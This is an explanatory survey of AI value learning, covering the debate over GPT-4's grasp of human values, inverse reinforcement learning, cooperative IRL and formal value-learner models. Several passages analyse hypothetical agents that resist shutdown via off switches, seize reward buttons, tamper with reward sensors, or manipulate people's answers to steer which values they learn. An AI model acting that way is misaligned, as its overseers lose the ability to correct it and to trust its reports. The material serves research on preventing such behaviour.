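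Yudkowsky contrasted this with giving an AI ten commandments. He imagined human psychology as a sum of components U₁, U₂, U₃ and so on, though he noted that it doesn't really run on a utility function. Even if ten commandments conveyed the first ten components fairly well, the AI would ignore U₁₁ to U₂₄₅, so it might keep people from harm at the expense of their liberty.

Yudkowsky meant the procedure only as a starting point. Two days after writing the essay, he decided that the rules about agreement didn't necessarily belong in the procedure, and that its main task was to find out what people would want in its place. If they didn't want their extrapolated wishes carried out at all, the system would replace itself or shut down.

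A procedure can be much shorter than the values it finds because the long description stays in people's brains, where the machine can study it. In the terms of the counting argument, the procedure replaces a few hundred labels with a vastly larger source of evidence. But people still have to write the procedure, and a mistake in it affects everything that follows. According to an Arbital passage quoted in Matthew Barnett's *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), a rule for finding human values is plausibly much simpler than the values themselves, but as of 2017 every formal proposal for one had quickly failed.

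The AI researcher Paul Christiano had tried to define such a procedure mathematically in *A Formalization of Indirect Normativity* (2012). "Indirect normativity" is Bostrom's name for this general approach. Christiano's version starts from detailed measurements of a person's brain and takes the simplest mathematical model that predicts them. The AI's goal is to maximize whatever utility function that model would write down after thinking for as long as it liked in a simulated room with a practically unlimited computer. Nobody has to run the simulation, because the AI can reason about its result as it would about any hard mathematical question. However, an error in the brain model would become part of the goal, and so would any madness that the simulated person developed.

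Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) separated the question of which values an AI should have from the question of how to install them, which he called the value-loading problem. He argued that writing values in directly fails because happiness, for example, would have to be defined in terms of the basic operations of a programming language. One alternative he considered was value learning, which he illustrated with a sealed envelope. Someone writes down a set of values, seals them in an envelope and gives an AI the goal of realizing whatever the envelope describes. The AI's goal never changes, but the AI learns more about what the goal requires. Neither this proposal nor Yudkowsky's 2001 idea of goals as hypotheses explains how to make a machine's goal refer to the right thing, which in Bostrom's example is the contents of the envelope.

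Bostrom also identified a problem of timing, since a simple AI can't yet represent human values, while a very capable one might resist attempts to change its goals.

### What language models' grasp of human values shows

The timing problem is worst if machines come to understand human concepts only shortly before they become superintelligent. Language models understood many of these concepts much earlier. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, gave sensible answers to ethical questions and usually did what people meant rather than what they literally said. Barnett argued that Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleagues Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger should therefore expect alignment to be easier than they had thought.

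Barnett did not accuse them of having believed that AI would fail to understand human values. The essay is about the narrower problem of producing a function that people can consult to find out how good any outcome is. A machine could understand values perfectly and still lie about them or stay silent. GPT-4 gave its judgements openly, and Barnett thought they were nearly as reliable as an ordinary person's. People could soon ask a later model whether an outcome was good and use its answers as the function. A commenter restated this in terms of program length, saying that a program needs very few bits to tell a machine to ask GPT what is good, and Barnett accepted the summary.

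Barnett cited a 2017 talk by Soares as evidence that MIRI had expected this part to be hard. Soares discussed the Disney film *Fantasia*, in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. He called this a fairly realistic picture of AI, partly because the broom's objective left out other things Mickey cared about. In Barnett's view, the complexity of value shows that machines must learn human values rather than have them written in, but it is little evidence of how hard alignment is after that.

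Yudkowsky replied that he had never expected a superintelligence to have trouble predicting people's judgements. He said the difficulty was getting those judgements into its preferences, and that complexity made this harder because there was more to get in. He compared better prediction to better ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine, which might be a real part of the machine if anyone could build one but are no reason to expect success. In May 2024 he added a note to the Outcome Pump essay, explaining that he had deliberately left AI out of its example and that the example concerned how much a machine would have to value, not what it could understand.

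The record partly supports both sides. In 2004 Yudkowsky ranked choosing a good goal as only the second hardest of three problems. The hardest was designing a goal that would stay fixed as the AI rewrote itself and would do what its programmers thought it did. This ranking fits his later account of where the main difficulty lay. But the *Fantasia* talk presents an incomplete objective as a serious danger in its own right. Bensinger acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky had not expected AI to become so good with language so early, and said that this changed some of their models of AI.

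Bensinger made the strongest argument that getting an AI to care about human values is harder than getting it to understand them. He wrote that reality "bites back" against false beliefs but not against bad preferences. A system that reasons poorly about psychology will probably also make mistakes in economics or astrophysics, so training on almost anything pushes it to reason better. Such training doesn't push it to care about people in the same way, because caring less about them won't make its astrophysics worse.

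Another commenter answered that training can penalize bad preferences as well as false beliefs. If half the training examples reward good conduct, the system is penalized as much for bad conduct as for a false belief. Bensinger replied that a system with some unrelated goal, such as calculating digits of pi, might behave well because it expected this to serve its goal, and would then earn the same reward as a system that cared about behaving well. Others doubted that anyone could know that GPT-4 predicts human preferences without having them, since it acts on them in practice.

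A further reply applies description length to goals. The more a system knows about the world, the fewer bits it takes to specify any goal in terms of that knowledge. This makes good goals easier to specify, but also bad ones, such as whatever people will rate highly. The important question is whether the intended goal has become simpler relative to the others that fit the training, and GPT-4's good answers are not enough to settle it.

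Soares raised a different objection, that the hard part of specifying values is identifying which futures would still be good after a superintelligence had optimized for them. A machine could know to call an ambulance for a woman in labour and still be unable to do this. Soares doubted that ordinary people could describe such futures directly either, and thought that some indirect procedure was probably the right approach. Barnett answered that if people could identify such futures indirectly, language models would soon be able to as well. The disagreement is about whether a function that is reliable on familiar cases stays reliable when a powerful system searches for whatever scores highest on it, which conversations with GPT-4 don't test.

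The dispute has since moved towards how closely an AI's motives need to match human ones. Yudkowsky and Soares restated the pessimistic case in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* is more hopeful. It points out that image classifiers make mistakes no person would make, yet can be reliable enough for real use, even on unfamiliar images. An AI with strange motives might likewise be safe enough if it reliably turned down chances to take control from people, which would require far less than an entire human morality. But the essay also warns that relying on this in machines smarter than humans is extremely dangerous.

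## Inferring a reward function from human behaviour, 1998 to 2016

If a few hundred yes-or-no judgements can't convey what people value, a machine needs richer evidence, and people's everyday behaviour provides plenty. Machine learning researchers had been studying how to use such evidence since 1998, for reasons that had little to do with superintelligence.

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) starts from behaviour and looks for a reward function that would explain it. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, posed the problem in a three-page paper, *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments* (1998). One motive came from biology, where scientists cannot directly observe the reward function of a bee or a horse and may guess it wrong. According to *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Russell thought IRL could provide models of human and animal behaviour, which are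 hard to specify directly. Another motive was apprenticeship, in which a machine would learn a skill by working out what an expert was trying to achieve.

### A problem with too many answers

Russell and Andrew Ng developed the idea in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). In the simplest case, the observer knows a person's whole policy and how each action changes the world, and assumes the policy is the best possible. The observer then looks for the reward functions that would make it the best.

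The value of a state is the reward there plus the discounted value of whatever comes next. If the reward depends only on the current state, the person's next action can't change it, so the action matters only through where it leads. A policy is therefore optimal if, in every state, its action leads to a next state at least as valuable, on average, as any other action would. Oh's lecture slides, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derive this in a few lines. In matrix form, the condition is

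(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0

Here R lists the reward of each state, P₁ contains the probabilities of moving between states under the observed actions, Pₐ contains the corresponding probabilities under an alternative action a, and I is the identity matrix. The expression (I − γP₁)⁻¹R gives the value of each state if the person keeps taking the observed actions. The inequality has to hold for every state and every alternative action.

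A person lives in a flat with two rooms, a kitchen and a study. At each step they can stay put or change rooms, and the discount factor is 0.9. A step in the kitchen is worth k and a step in the study is worth s. The person always goes to the kitchen and stays there. Starting in the kitchen, they collect k + 0.9k + 0.81k + … = 10k. Starting in the study, they collect s and then 0.9 × 10k, or s + 9k. Their policy is optimal if 10k is at least s + 9k, which holds when k is at least s.

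A reward of 1 for the kitchen and 0 for the study meets this condition, as does 5 for the kitchen and 4 for the study. A reward of 0 for both also meets it, because every policy then earns a total of zero and going to the kitchen ties for best. This all-zero reward fits any behaviour in any environment, including that of someone who always went to the study. A robot that adopted it would have no reason to do one thing for the person rather than another.

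Some of the ambiguity is harmless because, as with utility, the zero point and unit are arbitrary, so rewards of 5 and 4 are equivalent to 1 and 0. The ambiguity matters more if the flat also has a garden. If the person goes straight from the garden to the kitchen too, the garden could be worth anything up to k, and the observer can't tell whether the person prefers it to the study, which a robot would need to know if the kitchen flooded.

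Ng and Russell suggested choosing the reward that separates the observed policy as far as possible from other policies. This rule produces a single answer without further evidence about the person, and linear programming, a standard technique, can compute it efficiently. If rewards must lie between −1 and 1, the rule gives the kitchen 1 and the study −1, which rules out the all-zero reward. With the garden included, it gives both the study and the garden −1, although nothing the person did shows that they like the two equally little.

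### Matching an expert driver

Engineers had a practical reason to infer reward functions from behaviour, because these were hard to write by hand even for ordinary tasks such as driving. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) used highway driving as its example. A good driver trades off speed against a safe distance, keeps away from kerbs and pedestrians, and avoids changing lanes too often. Abbeel and Ng could drive, but didn't believe they could write down the right weight for each of these. They reported that, in practice, engineers adjusted rewards by hand until the robot did what they wanted. A footnote added that the true reward might be easy to state in English, perhaps as "personal happiness", but that a learning algorithm needs it as a function of the states of the road.

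Their method assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of features that the designer has listed. Suppose there are only two features, being in the middle lane and being too close to another car, and the expert's discounted totals for them are 8 and 0.5. With weights of 0.6 and −0.4, the expert earns 0.6 × 8 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 4.6. Any other policy with the same totals also earns 4.6, and the two policies would still earn equal rewards if the weights were different. A learner that matches the expert's totals will therefore do as well as the expert without identifying the expert's weights.

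To find such a policy, the algorithm starts with an arbitrary one and finds the weights under which the expert outperforms it by the widest margin. It then uses reinforcement learning to find the best policy for those weights, adds that policy to its collection, and finds new weights under which the expert outperforms every policy in the collection. It stops when no weights give the expert more than a tiny advantage. Abbeel and Ng proved that this takes a limited number of rounds, and that some mixture of the collected policies then scores nearly as well as the expert on the expert's unknown reward. If the listed features don't fully capture that reward, the loss grows only in proportion to what they miss.

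Abbeel and Ng pointed out that the algorithm need not find the expert's real weights. This doesn't matter for a robot that drives on the same roads as its teacher. But they had justified learning a reward, instead of copying actions, by noting that reinforcement learning treats the reward as "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* similarly argues that a small change in the environment can make a learned policy useless while the reward still applies. That benefit depends on having the right reward, which matching an expert's totals doesn't guarantee.

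### Noisily rational taxi drivers

Margin methods look for a single reward that makes the demonstrated behaviour both optimal and clearly better than the alternatives, but real demonstrators also make mistakes. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) noted in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that such a reward may then not exist. Matching feature totals has a different weakness, because many mixtures of policies can have the same totals and the method gives no way to choose among them.

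Their solution is to assign a probability to every possible path. Among all the assignments that match the demonstrated totals, the method selects the one with the greatest entropy, which means the one that adds the least further information. When actions have predictable results, the probability of a path is then proportional to e raised to the power of its reward. A path worth one unit more than another is about 2.7 times as likely, and a path worth three units more is about 20 times as likely. Researchers use the term noisily rational, or Boltzmann-rational, for a person who chooses in this way, making small mistakes often but serious ones rarely.

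The algorithm starts with guessed weights and calculates how much of each feature they predict. It then raises the weight of any feature that is more common in people's real paths than predicted, and lowers the weight of any that is less common. When the predicted and real totals agree, the learner has the same guarantee of matching the expert as in Abbeel and Ng's method.

Assuming noisy choices also solves the problem of the all-zero reward, under which every path is now equally likely. Someone who didn't care which room they were in would choose the kitchen 20 times running only about once in a million tries. An observer who sees someone do this can be confident that the person prefers the kitchen, provided that people really are noisily rational.

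Ziebart and colleagues tested the method on 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, whose GPS devices recorded more than 100,000 miles over 12 weeks. The road map had over 300,000 segments, and each route was described by 22 features, such as miles of interstate and the number of hard left turns. The algorithm learned from a fifth of the usable trips and predicted the routes of the rest from their start and end points. On average, 78.8% of the distance of its predicted routes matched the driver's actual route, compared with 75.3% for a margin method and 72.4% for a model that always predicted the fastest route.

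Researchers have to decide what kind of noise to assume before the learning starts, and their decision affects what the learner concludes about drivers' preferences. Suppose three equally good routes lead to the same place, and two of them share their first turning. If drivers choose randomly among whole routes, each route has a one-in-three chance. If they choose randomly at each junction, the route that branches off alone has a 50% chance and the other two have 25% each. An earlier kind of model assumed random choices at each junction, and it predicted the taxi routes slightly less well than the whole-route model.

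The taxi data shows that the method predicts routes, which is what route-planning software needs. The data is weaker evidence that the learned weights describe what the drivers wanted, because a driver who avoids a road out of habit leaves the same GPS trace as one who dislikes it.

### From prediction to alignment

In the mid-2010s, Russell proposed IRL as a way to align advanced AI with human values. In an essay for the website Edge, he complained that AI researchers treated the utility function as something supplied from outside, which let them blame the function instead of the machine for a stupid decision. People expect one another to learn what is desirable as well as what is true, and he thought machines should do the same. A household robot that watched its owner make coffee in the morning would learn something about when coffee is desirable.

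Russell conceded in the essay that people are inconsistent, irrational and weak-willed. He was still hopeful, partly because so much writing and film records what people do and other people's attitudes to it, and because learning human values did not seem harder in principle than learning about the rest of the world. A cautious machine that started out very uncertain about human values would also have a reason to consult people at length before doing anything serious.

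Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell (2016) turned this into a mathematical model in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They saw two problems with applying IRL directly. First, if the owner wanted coffee, a robot that adopted the owner's reward function as its own would try to get coffee for itself, so they gave the robot the fixed objective of maximizing the human's reward. Second, IRL assumes that the human does the task as if nobody were watching, but someone who just makes coffee efficiently doesn't teach the robot much. A person who wanted the robot to learn would also show it where the spare coffee was and what to do if the pot stayed on the heat too long.

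Cooperative IRL is a game between a human and a robot. It begins with a random draw of θ, a number or list of numbers that describes what the human wants. The human sees θ, while the robot knows only how likely each value was. At every step both players see the state of the world, choose their actions and observe each other's choice. The human's reward function then gives both players the same reward.

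In the paper's example, a human and a robot make paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ, and θ is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. The human goes first and can make two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each.

Suppose θ is 0.49, so the human slightly prefers staples. If she ignores the robot, she makes two staples, worth 1.02, because one of each is worth only 1. A robot that expects her to ignore it concludes that θ is below 0.5, takes the average of the remaining values, 0.25, and makes 90 staples, worth 45.9, for a total of 46.92. But if she makes one of each, the robot concludes that she values the two about equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50, for a total of 51. She gives up 0.02 on her own turn and gains 4.1 on the robot's.

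This is why the human teaches the robot without anyone programming that behaviour. She shares in the robot's later reward, so she benefits from choosing an action that is slightly worse in itself but more informative. In the best joint strategy, she makes one of each whenever θ lies between about 0.446 and 0.554, and the robot interprets her choice accordingly. An expert who ignored the robot would make one of each only if θ were exactly 0.5.

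For the same reason, the robot can benefit from asking questions. If it had to act without observing the human, its best choice would be to make 50 of each, for a reward of 50. If it knew θ, it could always choose the best of its three options and would average about 67.8. A truthful answer to "which do you prefer?" could therefore raise its average reward by up to 17.8. Yudkowsky's 2001 design valued questions on similar grounds, but cooperative IRL specifies what the evidence is and how the robot should act on it.

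Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested how much teaching helps a robot learn a reward function, using a simulated navigation task with 500 randomly chosen reward functions. The robot inferred each one with maximum-entropy IRL. An expert demonstrator went straight to the most rewarding place and stayed there, so the robot learned little except where that place was. A demonstrator that took the robot's learning into account also visited other rewarding places. Teaching cut the robot's average loss from 11.3 to 0.2 with three features, and from 16.1 to 4.3 with ten. Both demonstrators were algorithms, and the teacher was given the robot's learning method, so the experiment shows how much good teaching could help rather than how well people teach.

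Russell drew a further consequence in a set of slides on value alignment. A robot with a fixed objective has an incentive to disable its own off switch, because it can't achieve the objective while off. A robot that is unsure what the human wants has a reason to leave the switch alone, because it can expect the human to press it only when that leads to a better outcome by the human's standards. This reason disappears if the robot becomes certain of the human's reward or comes to think the human presses switches by mistake.

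The model assumes that the human knows her own reward function exactly and that it stays the same throughout the game. The designers have to specify the form of that function and the probabilities that the robot starts with. The best joint strategy also requires both players to follow a plan that they could have agreed on beforehand. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged that programming people to follow such a plan may not be feasible, and left open how two independent players would arrive at one.

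They also wrote that AI misalignment comes entirely from what the robot doesn't know, because if people could describe the correct reward function, they could program it in. Their claim leaves out the problem Yudkowsky had ranked as the hardest, which was getting a machine to adopt a goal and keep it. In cooperative IRL, the robot has to learn the goal instead of people writing it down, but in both designs the machine maximizes an explicit reward function.

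### Preferences and irrationality

Every method so far assumes something about how people act on what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what an observer could learn without such an assumption.

Armstrong and Mindermann described a person as a reward function combined with a planner, meaning whatever turns the reward into behaviour, including all the person's rationality and biases. The observer sees only the behaviour and has to infer both parts. They assumed, in the observer's favour, that it already knows what the person would do in every situation, so it could learn nothing from further observation.

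Suppose someone chooses coffee over tea every morning. At least three explanations fit:

| Explanation | Reward for coffee | Reward for tea | How the person chooses | What a helpful robot would bring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 1 | 0 | Takes the best option | Coffee |
| Anti-rational | −1 | 0 | Takes the worst option | Tea |
| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | Takes coffee regardless of reward | Either |

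Observing someone in new situations can't show whether they always do the best thing by one reward function or the worst thing by its reverse, because both produce the same behaviour whatever the choice is. This problem is worse than the one with the study and the garden, where an observer could close the kitchen and see where the person went. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that for any reward function, some planner would turn it into the observed behaviour. Using an earlier theorem, they added that whatever the robot does, some reward function compatible with the evidence makes its loss at least half the worst possible loss.

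Armstrong and Mindermann showed that choosing the simplest explanation, as scientists usually do when many theories fit the same data, doesn't help. They measured simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that generates the explanation. Any explanation has to contain enough information to reproduce the person's behaviour, and the indifferent explanation contains almost nothing else, so it is about as short as an explanation can be. The anti-rational explanation adds only two minus signs to the rational one, one to the reward and one to the planner. A programming language could be designed to make the true explanation short, but in any language where simple operations like these have short programs, the true reward function and its opposite are about equally simple.

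Armstrong and Mindermann also argued that a realistic explanation of a person's behaviour is longer than the degenerate ones. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of someone's preferences would have to include how far each such choice departs from what they really want. People's judgements about this vary between cultures, and some participants in another experiment changed their minds about what was rational after hearing an argument. Armstrong and Mindermann presented this argument about length as a conjecture, and it is less secure than their point about minus signs, which doesn't depend on it.

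The result is a problem for Russell's suggestion that learning values is no harder in principle than learning about the rest of the world. Wrong forecasts will eventually expose a mistaken theory of the weather, but the anti-rational theory of the coffee drinker always predicts correctly what they will drink, so better prediction alone will not correct it.

Maximum-entropy IRL avoids the anti-rational explanation by assuming that people tend to choose what they value. This assumption is sensible, and Armstrong and Mindermann noted that noisy rationality fits human behaviour better in several data sets. But it treats mistakes as random, and many human mistakes are systematic. If someone wants to give up smoking but lights a cigarette every evening, the learner will infer that they value smoking more than their health, and another month of observation will increase its confidence. A robot with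 a mistaken model of a person can therefore make disastrous decisions with high confidence.

Yet people work out what others want all the time, and often agree about it. Someone who sees a friend drinking coffee, for example, usually assumes the friend likes it. Armstrong and Mindermann accepted this and concluded that people share assumptions about preferences and rationality that go beyond simplicity and don't come from observation alone. They called these normative assumptions and hoped that a small number of them, with enough data, would be sufficient. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out IRL, but it does mean that someone has to supply a theory of human error. In the methods above, researchers wrote that theory by hand.

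Later work has added assumptions to narrow the possible interpretations of a person's behaviour. One approach, which Armstrong and Mindermann called a promising first try, starts with a noisily rational planner and adjusts it to fit someone who makes systematic mistakes. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021), showed that an observer can recover a reward function, up to an added constant, by watching the same agent in sufficiently different environments or with two different discount factors. This works only if the agent's choices follow the noisily rational pattern. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Using Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) makes the calculation easier with standard prediction methods, but also assumes a policy that is optimal in some sense for a known discount factor.

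Other kinds of evidence can help. If the coffee drinker says that they enjoy coffee, the anti-rational explanation looks absurd, but only if the observer assumes that people usually mean what they say. Later researchers asked people to compare two examples of behaviour instead of collecting demonstrations, which requires a similar assumption about people's answers.

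## Formal models of agents that learn their utility function, 2011 to 2016

Inverse reinforcement learning relies on one kind of evidence, human behaviour. Between 2011 and 2016, a few theorists studied the more general question of how an agent should act while it is still learning what to value. They worked mostly with idealized agents like AIXI, so their results are more about how to define agents than about programs anyone could run on a large problem.

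### Dewey's three decision rules

Daniel Dewey's *Learning What to Value* (2011) compares three kinds of agent. Each considers every possible history h, meaning the complete sequence of its actions and observations until the end of its life, and takes the action with the highest expected score. The agents differ only in how they score a history:

| Agent | Score of a history h |
|---|---|
| Reward maximizer | r₁ + r₂ + … + rₘ, the sum of the rewards in h |
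| Fixed-utility maximizer | U(h), where U is a single utility function |
| Value learner | P(U given h) × U(h), added up over a pool of candidate utility functions |

AIXI is a reward maximizer. Suppose a person presses a button to reward such an agent for each cup of coffee it makes. While the agent is weak, making coffee is its best way to get reward, so it seems to have learned to value coffee. A much more capable agent would get more reward by seizing the button. Dewey thought more training would not prevent this, because each press only teaches the agent more about what leads to reward.

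A fixed-utility maximizer that values cups of coffee has no reason to hold down the button, because doing so makes no coffee. Like Omohundro's self-improving machines, it would also protect its utility function from changes, but someone has to write that function correctly at the start.

Dewey's value learner was meant to avoid both problems. The agent's designer supplies a pool of candidate utility functions and a rule, P(U | h), that gives the probability that a candidate U is the right one after a history h. Yudkowsky's external reference semantics had already treated goals as hypotheses in 2001, and Dewey expressed a similar idea as an equation.

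Suppose a robot thinks there is a 0.7 chance that its user wants coffee and a 0.3 chance that they want tea. The right drink is worth 1 and the wrong one 0. If the robot acts at once, its best choice is coffee, which has an expected value of 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7. It could also ask, which reduces the value by 0.05 but tells it which drink the user wants. It would then bring the right drink, so asking is worth 1 − 0.05 = 0.95.

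The robot asks only because it scores each history by the probabilities it will have at the end of that history. If it used its current probabilities, bringing coffee after hearing "coffee" would score 0.7 and bringing tea after hearing "tea" would score 0.3. Asking would then be worth 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 − 0.05 = 0.53, and the robot would bring coffee without asking. Armstrong warned that designers can easily make this mistake without noticing. Everitt and Hutter (2016) pointed out in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* that a value learner that updated its probabilities but always judged the future by its current ones would have a reason to avoid learning, or even to remove its own ability to learn.

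### What the designer has to supply

The value learner is less different from a fixed-utility maximizer than it looks. The forum post *Value learners & wireheading* observes that if the candidates' probabilities depend only on the history, the weighted sum is itself a utility function over histories. In the coffee example, it gives these scores:

| History | Score |
|---|---|
| Bring coffee without asking | 0.7 |
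| Bring tea without asking | 0.3 |
| Ask, hear "tea", bring tea | 0.95 |
| Ask, hear "tea", bring coffee | −0.05 |

A fixed-utility maximizer given a complete table of this kind would behave exactly like the value learner. The learning consists entirely of how the scores depend on what the user says, which the designer decides in advance.

Dewey's equation does not specify the pool of candidate utility functions or the rule for what counts as evidence. If the user wants hot chocolate and the pool covers only coffee and tea, the robot will never learn this, however clearly the user asks. The evidence rule also has to connect the word "tea" with a wish for tea. The robot can't learn that connection from experience, because it hears the word but never observes the true utility function. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Everitt, Hutter and colleagues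 argue that for learners of this type, including the robot in cooperative IRL, the designer must specify how the data relate to the intended reward, since the agent cannot learn this within the model.

It is also unclear how much of the theory would hold for a machine with limited computing power. *Value learners & wireheading* considers an agent that looks only a fixed number of steps ahead. Such an agent has a reason to interfere with its future self. It is like a hedonist who cares only about the next three years and takes out a loan due just after that. In two years, the hedonist will start worrying about repayment and stop enjoying the money, so today the hedonist wants to prevent that worry. Similarly, an agent that looks three steps ahead would prefer its next self to look only two steps ahead.

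### Agents that steer their own learning

The robot's score depends on what the user says, which the robot can influence. Dewey argued that this was harmless as long as the probabilities were coherent. When the robot asks its question, the probability of coffee has a 0.7 chance of rising to 1 and a 0.3 chance of falling to 0, so its average stays at 0.7. If the robot knew it could get a particular answer by pestering the user, that answer should not change the probability, just as a forced message was not evidence in Yudkowsky's design. A coherent learner can therefore expect to become more certain, but it cannot expect the probability of coffee to rise.

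This argument requires the robot's evidence rule to agree with its predictions. If a robot is sure it would hear "coffee" if it asked, and it would believe the answer, then it must already be sure that coffee is right. Dewey's equation does not guarantee this agreement, and a simple rule such as "stay undecided until someone tells you the answer" violates it.

In *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (2015), Armstrong, then at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, showed how learning values could go wrong. His example, named after an Eddie Izzard comedy sketch, is an agent that assigns equal probability to two goals, baking cakes and killing people. It can either bake one cake or cause three deaths, and each cake or death is worth 1 under the matching goal. If the agent has no idea what answer it would get, asking which goal is correct and acting on the answer has an expected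 value of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2. Causing three deaths without asking has an expected value of 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, so the agent asks.

Suppose the agent has worked out that the answer would be "cake". If it asks, it will value only cake and can make only one, so asking is worth 1. If it doesn't ask, it stays evenly split between cake and death, and three deaths are still worth 1.5. It therefore avoids asking and kills three people. If cakes had been the easier goal, it would have made an effort to get someone to confirm that cake was the right goal.

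Armstrong suggested that an agent could steer the answers it received without force, by choosing whom to ask, waiting until they were tired, or using leading questions. It could also exploit the trolley problem, in which people judge pulling a lever to divert a train towards one person differently from pushing someone in front of it. An agent that generalizes from a few moral judgements could present whichever version led to the conclusion it preferred.

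Armstrong's remedy was a condition he called conservation of expected ethics. Whatever the agent does, the probability it expects to assign to each utility function later must equal the probability it assigns now. This rules out the agent that avoids hearing "cake", but Armstrong found that it was not enough. Suppose the agent can produce either three of one thing (cakes or deaths) or one of the other, and will learn which is easier before it acts. A reliable source is about to tell it that the harder goal is the right one. Cake and death each remain 50% likely on average, but listening lowers the agent's expected score from 1.5 to 1, so it still has a reason not to listen. Armstrong therefore required the condition to hold given any fact about the world. He admitted that it wasn't clear how to design such an agent, and that the stronger condition might be too strict to be useful.

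Armstrong also proposed an agent that is indifferent to changes in its goals. Suppose it expects to score 10 if it keeps goal u, but only 4 under a new goal v. When an authorized signal changes its goal, it receives a one-off compensation of 10 − 4 = 6, so it expects 10 either way. It fully pursues u before the change and v after it, and gains nothing by causing or blocking the signal. But the agent has no reason to protect the equipment that updates its values, and it will sacrifice anything it may value later for a tiny gain in what it values now. The design also does not address how to get the agent to arrive at human-friendly values, which Armstrong regarded as a much bigger problem.

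*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) later gave a simpler example of why averages are not enough. A coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent is rewarded if its side wins. Before the toss, it can swap the two rewards without swapping sides, so that it is rewarded for losing. The chance of being rewarded for a white win is 50% either way, but losing is much easier than winning, so the agent swaps.

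They also trained agents in a small simulated grid, where an agent could ask its mother or father whether to become a banker or a doctor. Collecting money was worth 10 to a banker, and collecting a stethoscope was worth 1 to a doctor. Until it asked, the agent gave each career equal weight. When both parents were certain to answer "doctor", the agent learned not to ask and took the money. It valued this at 4.9, after a small penalty for moving, but it scored −0.1 by the doctor's standard. A version that pursued whichever career the mother would have named went straight to the stethoscope and scored 0.9.

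The second agent was an example of what Armstrong and colleagues call uninfluenceable learning, in which the right reward depends on facts that the agent can discover but not change. They illustrated the idea with instructions like Bostrom's sealed envelope. An agent told to maximize the reward that someone wrote in an envelope an hour ago can only find out what was written. If the instruction refers to what the envelope will contain in an hour, the agent can write the message itself. If it refers to what the envelope would have contained had nobody turned the agent on, the agent again can't change the answer. An uninfluenceable learner may still be dangerous. Everitt and colleagues note that it can have an incentive to learn more about what the user wants, perhaps by forcibly interrogating them.

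### Hibbard's models and Everitt and Hutter's constraint

A robot could also deceive itself without involving the user. In 2011 Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau described a "delusion box", a device that lets an agent alter its own observations. If a robot's utility function counts the cups of coffee in its camera image, the robot can satisfy it by taping a photograph of coffee over the lens.

In *Model-based Utility Functions* (2012), Hibbard's answer was to calculate utility in two steps. The agent first uses its history to infer a model of the world, then applies the utility function to that model instead of its raw observations. For example, a robot that has taped a photograph over its camera can infer that the desk behind the photograph is still empty. Hibbard argued from examples, and Everitt and colleagues note that he explained only for specific cases how the method solves the problem.

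Hibbard's method requires someone to specify the utility function before the agent has learned its model. A goal such as "coffee on the desk" has to match something in that model, whose form the designer may not know in advance. Everitt and Hutter pointed out that this would be very hard if the model were inside a neural network that people could not interpret.

Everitt and Hutter proposed value reinforcement learning to combine the convenience of rewards with Hibbard's protection against self-deception. A person gives the agent rewards, but the agent treats each reward as evidence about the person's utility function. Without a further constraint, the agent still just maximizes reward. If it receives a reward of 1 in some state of the world, it rules out every utility function that assigns that state any other value. All the remaining functions assign the state 1, so the utility the agent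 expects always equals the reward it observes.

Their example is a chess-playing agent that can bring about either a neutral position or a loss. It considers two utility functions:

| Utility function | Probability | Neutral position | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losing is bad (the true one) | 2/3 | 0 | −1 |
| Losing is good | 1/3 | 0 | 1 |

The agent can also tamper with its reward sensor. If it loses on purpose and fixes the sensor at 1, the evidence will show that losing is good. It expects a score of 1 from this and 0 from the neutral position, so it chooses to lose. Like the agent in the cake example, it steers its learning towards the easier goal, but it does so by falsifying the evidence.

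To solve this, Everitt and Hutter allowed the agent to take only actions that keep two sets of predictions consistent. The agent's model of the world predicts what reward it will observe in each state, and its beliefs about utility functions predict what reward that state should give. If the agent makes the sensor always read 1, its world model predicts a reward of 1 with certainty after a loss, but its beliefs about utility give that reward a probability of 1/3, so the action is not allowed. If the agent loses with a sensor it has not altered, it expects 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3, so it prefers the neutral position.

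Everitt and Hutter proved that an agent limited to the permitted actions chooses according to its current beliefs about utility and gains nothing by manipulating the evidence. The constraint implies a version of Armstrong's conservation of expected ethics, but the agent can still learn. In their analogy, deciding to open a fridge does not change your belief about whether there is milk inside, but seeing the milk does. Tampering with the sensor is like holding a picture of milk in front of your eyes as you open the fridge.

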